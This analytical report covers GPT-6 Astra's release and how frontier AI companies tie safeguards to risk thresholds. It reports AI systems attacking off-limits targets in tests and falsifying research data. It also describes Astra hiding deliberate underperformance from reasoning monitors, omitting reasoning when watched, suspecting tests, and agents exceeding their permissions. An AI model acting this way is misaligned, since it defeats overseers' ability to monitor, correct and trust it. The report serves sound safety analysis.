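The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system, so the evidence does not quite prove that Astra meets the definition. However, a model may be able to do more than such tests show, and attackers could spend far longer than 41 hours on a target. Treating Astra as Critical was therefore cautious and probably right.

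### What the tests of the safeguards found

At release, Astra could help with defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked more advanced uses such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to open the blocked uses first to a small group of testers and then to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

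When asked to create an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Much of the protection therefore depends on who gets Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

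Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests of behaviour. The last row of the table is an exception, because a model that can control its visible reasoning is harder to monitor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused, from a fixed set | 59% | 91.5% |
| Runs with an attack on off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
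| Runs with falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| Samples in which the model followed instructions about its own reasoning | 48% | 93% |

The jailbreak test used prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier GPT models. This partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, so the gap between Sol and Astra exaggerates the improvement. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise the attacks. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's score is 88.4% to 94.4%.

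The test in the second row grew out of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a honeypot, an easier but forbidden target, nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in more than half of the runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what seems to be the same test, and its figure on an updated version is 59.6%. Astra's figure was zero in both cases. The company says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although it did penalise cheating in general.

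AISI got a less reassuring result from a related test, which simulated difficult hacking exercises where the internet appeared to have been left open by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

No real system was at risk, and Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. AISI does not yet know whether this affected Astra's behaviour. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation. But a model could mistake a real system for a simulation, and AISI notes that models from other developers have done so in past incidents.

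Four private companies also tried to get past the complete safeguards, knowing more about what was blocked than an ordinary user would. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. It estimates that one part of this work used 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip, but it does not publish how many jailbreaks the searches found. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the effort per jailbreak, which they would need to estimate risk using Clymer and colleagues' method.

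### From a refusal rate to a level of risk

The 91.5% refusal rate is hardly related to how much of the danger remains, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, while a criminal can choose the attack and keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Someone who finds a prompt that works can also reuse it until OpenAI blocks it.

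The refusal rate could also make the system look weaker than it is, because OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers, monitoring and account bans that protect the public product. Those safeguards would have stopped some of the attacks that fooled the model.

The rate also doesn't account for how much harm a successful jailbreak would do. The share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8, but Astra's success rate on the newer exploit test was 5.7 times GPT-6 Sol's. If harm per successful jailbreak rose by that same factor of 5.7, total harm would be slightly higher than before. Safeguards can therefore improve a great deal without keeping up with the model's capabilities. This calculation is an illustration and not an estimate for Astra, because neither ratio measures risk and the other layers of safeguards also changed.

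Estimating the residual risk would require the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success, as in the earlier cybercrime calculation. OpenAI describes three catastrophic scenarios but publishes no probability for any of them, with or without safeguards. Attackers could develop an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disrupt critical infrastructure, or break into international financial systems, causing billions of dollars in losses.

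It also states no maximum acceptable probability. The company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, which relied on an internal report. OpenAI has published only a summary of that report because the full version includes information that could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details of the safeguards' weaknesses, but publishing a risk tolerance would not help attackers.

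### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning with less evidence of misbehaviour, and it is much better at controlling what the reasoning contains.

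One test measured whether Astra could deliberately do badly without getting caught. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model did this without being told to.

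Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so they show that it can do so but not that it tends to without instruction. But in one test, Astra left more out of its reasoning after learning only that a monitor was reading it. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and in that test they caught every attack. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor on its products, although Astra avoided triggering the most urgent alert in some sabotage tests.

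The case for releasing Astra depends on alignment to make harmful actions by the model itself rare, and on monitoring to catch those that still happen. OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring because Astra did better on alignment tests. The company has not published the numbers needed to judge whether this is a good trade-off.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model takes 2 harmful actions per 100,000 tasks and monitors miss 1% of them. That leaves 2 undetected harmful actions in every 10 million tasks. If a newer model takes half as many harmful actions but monitors miss 5% of them, the number undetected rises to 5, even though the newer model behaves better.

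The two protections are also not fully independent. Part of the evidence for better alignment is that serious flags halved in the simulated coding tasks, and OpenAI produced those flags with a monitor that judged the model's reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour the monitor missed.

Another difficulty is that Astra suspects more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it is being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the result, OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had shown such signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The check is useful, but it misses suspicions that Astra did not write down. Apollo Research, the outside group that ran the test with falsified data, found signs of suspicion in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting.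 Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Covert underperformance would also lower scores on the capability tests, including those that placed Astra below Critical for biology and below High for automating AI research. There is no sign that Astra underperformed without being told to, but because it can hide deliberate failure, those scores are a weaker reason to omit the next level's safeguards.

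OpenAI promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It has not said what the limit is. A published figure, such as the minimum share of planted sabotage that monitors must catch, would let outsiders check whether the next model was within the limit.

### How well the framework worked

The framework did influence OpenAI's decisions in August. The company acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, instead of waiting for proof. It paused work that fell short of the new controls, accepted a delay to a major product, and published results that made the product look worse. Without a written threshold, managers would have found it easier to argue that Astra was only somewhat better than its predecessor.

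It is less clear how much of the pause came from the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its September account, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its systems. The Hugging Face breach seems to have started the pause, and the doubts about Astra then added to the delay. Without the breach, OpenAI might have paused much less.

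OpenAI also never stopped development completely. After the two weeks, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The framework called for a halt until the company had specified a standard of safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI published its description of what those safeguards must do on 1 September, four days after restarting the large run. Staff may well have agreed on the requirements before the restart, but outsiders had no chance to comment on them.

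Critics focused on the evidence about alignment. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that several of OpenAI's claims seem unjustified, including the claim that Astra cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The post also suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The published tests are weak evidence against this if Astra recognised them as tests.

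eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar point about the tension between a model that behaves better in tests and one whose reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI also released its first Critical model without setting the level of assurance that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had found missing in 2025.

On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card. It explained more fully how the tests related to Astra's training, and added that finding no failures in them does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction is sensible, but it should have informed the decision to release Astra.

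### After the release

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework it promised in August, and the April 2025 version still seems to be the latest. The company has published parts of a new approach, including its September essay on safety cases for training and its November description of three stages of protection, but neither contains new thresholds with matching safeguards.

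OpenAI did apply the existing levels to its next models, GPT-6 Sol and the faster GPT-6 Luna, which it released on 22 September and treated as High for cybersecurity. Both have the safeguards OpenAI designed for GPT-5.6 instead of the stronger ones it built for Astra. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for Astra. A lower rate may be acceptable for a less capable model, but without a set risk tolerance, nobody outside the company can tell whether either rate is high enough.

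A week later, OpenAI began using Astra in a product that gives it much more independence. The product's agents, called "dots", run continuously, each with its own cloud computer, and handle recurring work across email and other services. The original tests did not cover this use, so the company added new ones. In 100 runs, each with 166 malicious emails among 500, no attack succeeded. By the interval method used earlier for capability tests, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.6% per run.

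In another test, the agents worked through a series of related tasks, and their permissions changed along the way. They sometimes went beyond what the current task allowed, though without severe consequences. OpenAI found such violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten, which is far fewer than an agent will handle over months of work.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra but does not appear to have published a separate system card for it. Without one, outsiders can't compare its refusal rate with the first version's or tell whether it is even harder to monitor.

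## When safeguards are not ready or competitors go ahead

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards ready within four weeks of its first warning. A developer also needs a plan for when safeguards are not ready. It can stop training, keep the model inside the company, offer it only to a restricted group, or go ahead under an exception it wrote into its framework beforehand.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on which safeguard is missing. The next table uses the invented figures from the earlier safety case, where the tolerance was 5 attacks per 100,000 years. It assumes that vetting keeps out 98% of the attackers who would otherwise use the service.

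| Response | Attacks per 100,000 years if safeguards on use are missing | Attacks per 100,000 years if weight security is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | 101.5 | 101.6 |
| Release to vetted customers | 3.5 | 100.5 |
| Internal use only | 1.5 | 100.5 |
| Delete the weights | 0 | 0 |

If only the safeguards against misuse are missing, the developer can stay within the risk tolerance by vetting customers or using the model only internally. Neither measure helps if the weights are poorly protected, because someone who steals them can run the model without going through the developer. If the model might act against its developer, internal use may be the most dangerous option, since staff often give such a model access to the company's systems.

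A developer that promises to halt development should list which activities stop, who may restart them and on what evidence. OpenAI's 2025 framework would halt "further development" for Critical models, but OpenAI does not define the phrase. It could cover only further training of that model, or also work on its successors and its use by staff. Under the strictest reading, engineers could not run the model to test the safeguards that would end the halt.

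In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes two versions of a pause that a company could define for itself. In the first, the company stops all its frontier training runs, and in the second it also stops small-scale research into new capabilities. Its researchers move to alignment and product work in the meantime. Outsiders could probably check the first version more easily, since large runs need so much computing power, but under that version the company could keep inventing methods for its next model.

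OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also has milder options when safeguards fall short. It can ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when engineers can fix a faulty classifier in a week, but less helpful when nobody knows how to build the safeguard, because the only adequate recommendation may then be very disruptive.

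In 2023, METR suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if it believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Requiring this admission makes sense because a company would not make it lightly.

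### OpenAI's clause on competitors

Safeguards lose much of their value if a competitor offers an equally capable model without them. A criminal whom one model refuses can simply use the other, while honest customers still put up with wrongly blocked requests. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it:

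- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model at even the highest capability level, "critical risk", if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

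Public acknowledgement is the most useful of the three conditions, because outsiders could see at once that the standard had changed. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor would still allow a large drop in protection. If a competitor's safeguards stopped 10% of attacks, OpenAI could meet the requirement by stopping 11%, even if it had previously stopped 98%. The main check left would then be the company's own judgement that overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

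That judgement should be hardest to make when the competitor has developed a model but not released it, since criminals cannot use a model they cannot reach. Yet the clause mentions development as well as release. OpenAI would also have trouble using public information alone to confirm how good a competitor's safeguards are.

In its newer framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. The clause has no exception for competitors, but the company could consider a competitor's model when it decides what risk is acceptable. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the 2025 framework may change the clause.

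### Anthropic's change in version 3.0

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The 2024 exception was broader and applied if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that all of the company's commitments had in principle been conditional.

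Many readers still understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause. The company had called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It explains that its earlier policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, but the risk to society depends on all developers. In its view, if one company paused and the others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

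The policy also makes promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while its lead lasts |
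| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

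None of these commits to a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

The standard of evidence also affects whether the second promise applies. Suppose four competitors all had good safeguards, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. The other 59% of the time, the second promise would not apply, even though every competitor had good safeguards.

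Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker commitments for future models and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same decision if everyone knew what every company was doing, but when the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on the starting position.

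Anthropic added checks on arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

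Such a report needs extra approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. This requirement is a real safeguard, although the policy has no test for when a role is major.

Google DeepMind takes a similar view of collective action. Its framework states that its measures protect society only if other developers match them.

### Five models with almost no marginal risk each

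Suppose that five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and that together the models lead to 100 attacks per 100,000 years. The tolerance is still 5. Most attackers would switch to another model if their preferred one disappeared, but a few would give up. The invented figures below show how the risk falls as the companies withdraw their models one at a time.

| Unprotected models still available | Attacks per 100,000 years | Reduction from the latest withdrawal |
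|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | – |
| 4 | 99 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 94 | 3 |
| 1 | 85 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 85 |

With all five models on the market, each company can truthfully report that its own model adds only 1 attack per 100,000 years, a fifth of the tolerance. The five reported risks add up to 5 attacks per 100,000 years, which equals the tolerance, but the actual total is twenty times as high. Adding up marginal risks misses most of the danger because each company leaves out attacks that would still happen with a competitor's model if its own were unavailable.

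The same figures support the case for marginal risk. A company that withdraws alone loses revenue and deprives its honest users of benefits to prevent one attack in a hundred. Even if four companies withdrew, the risk would fall by only 15%. Anyone deciding whether pausing alone would help needs this calculation, but it cannot show whether the resulting total risk is tolerable.

One way to share responsibility is to average each company's effect over every possible order of withdrawal. Economists call this the Shapley value. Here it gives each company

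(1 + 2 + 3 + 9 + 85) ÷ 5 = 20

attacks per 100,000 years, so the five shares add up to the true total. Each share is four times the tolerance for all the models together. By this measure, no company could defend its release by pointing to the other four.

The example also assumes that the models are substitutes for one another. That is plausible for a criminal who needs one answer, but not for a model that might act on its own, since the possibility that one company's model will sabotage its developer does not make another company's model less likely to do so. If each of five models had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 4.9%. Withdrawing one model would lower it to 3.9%, so each model's marginal risk would be almost its full 1%.

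A company can still argue that if it stopped work on such a model, a less careful developer would build one first. That argument is a forecast about a race between developers, so it needs different evidence. The company would have to show that its own progress does not speed up its competitors and that its lead would make the outcome safer.

### Which world to compare with

The marginal risk of a release also depends on the baseline, which is the world the developer compares it with. In the five-company example, the last company to release could choose any of these three:

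| Baseline | Attacks without its model | Attacks with its model | Attacks it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable AI models | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Four competitors with good safeguards (invented total of 4) | 4 | 86 | 82 |
| The actual market, with four unprotected competitors | 99 | 100 | 1 |

The model is within the tolerance only when it is compared with the actual market. The company benefits from its competitors' carelessness in this comparison, because the model would look 82 times as dangerous if those competitors all had good safeguards.

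OpenAI uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. It judges whether a model is High for biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. To decide whether the safeguards are enough, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' current models. OpenAI could therefore judge a model dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, then waive some of them because of the risk other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon also uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

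A moving baseline can rise in small steps. If each new model adds 4 attacks per 100,000 years compared with the market just before its release, it stays within its company's limit of 5, but after ten releases the total has risen by 40. Some of the companies may have justified going ahead by pointing to their competitors' previous releases.

A developer might instead compare its release with what it expects competitors to do soon, as Anthropic's 2024 exception allowed. If it released the first unprotected model and a competitor released an equivalent one three months later, going first would add about a quarter of a year's risk. At 85 attacks per 100,000 years, that is a 0.02% chance of an attack, about four times what the tolerance allows for a whole year. The estimate would be too low if the first release prompted the competitor to hurry.

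A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because it doesn't change when the market gets riskier. A developer can also report the comparison with the current market, as Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to do. Readers could then see both how high the risk is and how little one company could change it.

### The defence of version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and had earlier helped METR come up with the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He had hoped the policies would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and create agreement about the risks. He thinks a pause by one company would accomplish little because some companies close to the frontier would treat it as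 an opportunity.

He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, but more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause during this period might look like a false alarm and make people less likely to listen to the next warning.

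Another argument is that the old policy made it harder to judge models honestly. Finding that a model had crossed the next major threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. His account is still strong evidence against letting developers judge whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Removing the threat of a forced stop makes an honest finding easier, but the finding may no longer affect what the company does.

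Karnofsky says the next thresholds were also unrealistic. They would probably have required protection from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. By contrast, the goal of resisting jailbreaks was difficult but achievable, and he believes it led many teams to do work they would otherwise have neglected. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to set more goals of this kind, although Anthropic says they are not hard commitments.

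### What the critics accept and reject

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They agree that the collective problem is real. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because a company that relied on the exception would have a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

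They still see a drawback, because a company that broke an explicit promise to pause would face public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, while one that published a report admitting to high risk and then released its model would attract less attention. Other developers might also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting its new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow cases.

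Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. This is a strong criticism because these measures would hardly slow the company down, so the collective problem cannot explain why it left them out.

Some critics felt misled because they had taken the pause as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression, but says the company had always been able to revise its policy. Critics also object to treating weak political support for regulation as fixed, because AI companies help shape that support. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

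Irving's post answers a different argument against unilateral pauses, by the writer Scott Alexander, but it also bears on Karnofsky's. He defends a pause that ends if other companies do not join, which would limit how much ground the careful company lost. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a pause everyone joined would bring a safety benefit of 100 units, while one that nobody joined would do 50 units of harm by putting less careful companies ahead. The pause would be worth trying only if the chance of everyone joining were above

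50 ÷ (100 + 50) = 33%

If the company resumed quickly and the harm was only 2 units, a 2% chance would be enough. These numbers are invented, and a failed pause might do more lasting damage if it made later warnings less credible. Even so, a short pause with a fixed end date seems to fit the grey zone better than an indefinite halt or no pause.

Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to agree to a pause on the condition that others pause too. They would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors' behaviour, which he says companies tend not to do. Anthropic's promises about competitors depend on this kind of evidence.

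### What one developer cannot supply

A global risk tolerance needs someone to set the total and divide it between developers, as in the earlier calculation of shared limits. A single company can choose a strict share for itself, but it can't assign shares to other developers, check whether they stay within those shares, or make them stop.

METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Anthropic now says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must argue that their systems are safe, and judge whether the arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that developers gain nothing by moving to the most lenient country.

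In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

Company leaders have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes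 relative to people.

Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a common measure for such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better predictions. It could help companies agree on when a limit applies if they all use the same text and nobody trains on it. But two models with the same perplexity can have very different safeguards, so perplexity cannot show whether either model is within a risk tolerance.

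To compare risks, an overseer would also need test results and evidence about safeguards from every developer, including some too sensitive to publish. It would also need a way to count the risk from weights that are already public, and the backing of governments that can block a model. In the five-company example, if four developers installed perfect safeguards and the fifth refused, the risk would still be 85 attacks per 100,000 years, seventeen times the tolerance.

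## Whether published frameworks make the link, and who checks

An overseer comparing developers would probably start with their published frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR reviewed twelve of them and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that have it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment measures | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
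| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Six companies have policies with all nine elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, although all three describe safeguards.

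Most companies therefore have the main parts of the chain from test result to safeguard. The count doesn't show whether those parts fit together, because a policy that promises "appropriate" safeguards scores the same as one that specifies them. The nine elements include neither a stated risk tolerance nor evidence that the safeguards are strong enough.

### Scores for the link itself

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, grades the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores range from 0% if the framework never mentions the practice to 100% if it describes the practice to the highest standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

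Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median score was 18%, and Cohere's framework scored lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best passages of all twelve would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another.

The overall ranking is a poor guide to how well a company ties safeguards to risk, because it weights four areas equally and only one of them covers tolerances, thresholds and the connection between them. OpenAI scored highest in that area with 28%, followed by Meta with 27%. Anthropic scored 21%, and its overall lead came mostly from its governance and safeguards. Even the composite framework would score only 39% in this area, its lowest score across the four.

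| What the framework should contain | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| A risk tolerance of any kind | 22% (Meta) | Almost all below 10% |
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | 10% | No company does this |
| A security goal for each capability threshold, in words | 90% (G42) | Most below 50% |
| The same goal in measurable terms | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Ten companies at 0% |
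| A goal for deployment measures, in words | 75% (OpenAI) | Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
| The same goal in measurable terms | 10% | No company does this |
| Reasons why the matched safeguards keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Six companies at 10% or below |
| Proof that containment measures reach their goal | 50% (Amazon) | Eight companies at 10% or below |
| Proof that deployment measures reach their goal | 25% (six companies) | The other six lower |

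Meta got the highest score for tolerance because it lists specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse. Neither company specifies the highest probability it would accept for these outcomes. Almost no company describes asking the public or outside experts how much risk to accept.

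Published frameworks match safeguards to capabilities better for containment than for deployment. One likely reason is that RAND had already published a scale of attackers, which Google DeepMind could adopt, while nobody has published an equivalent scale for people trying to misuse a model. Companies also tend to specify safeguards only for the next threshold. OpenAI described its security for High models in detail but not for Critical ones, and Anthropic had set no goals for ASL-4.

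Companies also offer little proof that their safeguards reach these goals. Amazon scored highest on containment because it checks some of its security with formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as intended. No comparable method exists for showing that a model will resist every jailbreak, so companies must rely on testing. OpenAI lists tests it could run on its deployment measures but does not commit to running them.

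Google DeepMind got a good score, 50%, for explaining why it pairs particular safeguards with each capability level. Unlike most other companies, it gives a reason for each security level. But its argument is still far from good, because its reasoning about weapons overlooks thieves who would sell or publish the model's weights.

### xAI's numbers

The Future of Life Institute compared leading developers' frameworks with the requirements of the EU's code of practice. It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Among the five companies that had one, xAI stood out for setting numerical limits on how its models behave. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK honesty test.

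The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied these limits to any threat scenario or to particular safeguards, although they look like the control thresholds missing from other frameworks. xAI does mention safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters on inputs and outputs, but the institute's review of safeguards found that these measures did not correspond to the limits. xAI does not specify in its framework which measure it would add or strengthen if a model answered 1 in 10 restricted questions.

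The limits also stay the same however capable the model is. In the earlier example with a tolerance of $10 million, Model A added $100 million of yearly harm without safeguards and Model B added $1 billion. Suppose, generously, that answering 1 in 20 dangerous questions lets through only 5% of the harm. Both models would then pass xAI's test, but Model A would add $5 million of yearly harm, which is within the tolerance, while Model B would add $50 million, five times the tolerance.

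The honesty limit is even harder to defend, because a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass, and nothing connects that figure to the chance that a model escapes its developer's control. The SaferAI study's results for xAI are consistent with this. The company scored 21% for analysing risk, above the median, but 5% for its safeguards, the lowest of the twelve.

### What a score leaves out

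Both assessments grade documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 although its policy had no cyber threshold, and a study of frameworks would not count that restriction in its favor.

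The scores also depend more on clarity than on caution. A company that openly accepted a 10% annual chance of a pandemic would score higher on risk tolerance than one that wrote only "acceptable" but in practice kept the chance below one in a million. This is a reasonable way to score, since outsiders can challenge a bad number more easily than a vague word, but it means a high score is not evidence of low risk.

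Assessors can disagree about the same text. SaferAI gave Meta 75% for matching security goals to capability levels, while the Future of Life Institute found no control thresholds in Meta's framework. SaferAI took its criteria from its own earlier proposal for managing AI risk, and it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it favoured G42. The one-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores is too small to mean much.

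Companies that published no framework are missing from the scores. SaferAI lists six that promised one at Seoul and had not produced it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. If each were scored as zero, the median would fall from 18% to about 14%.

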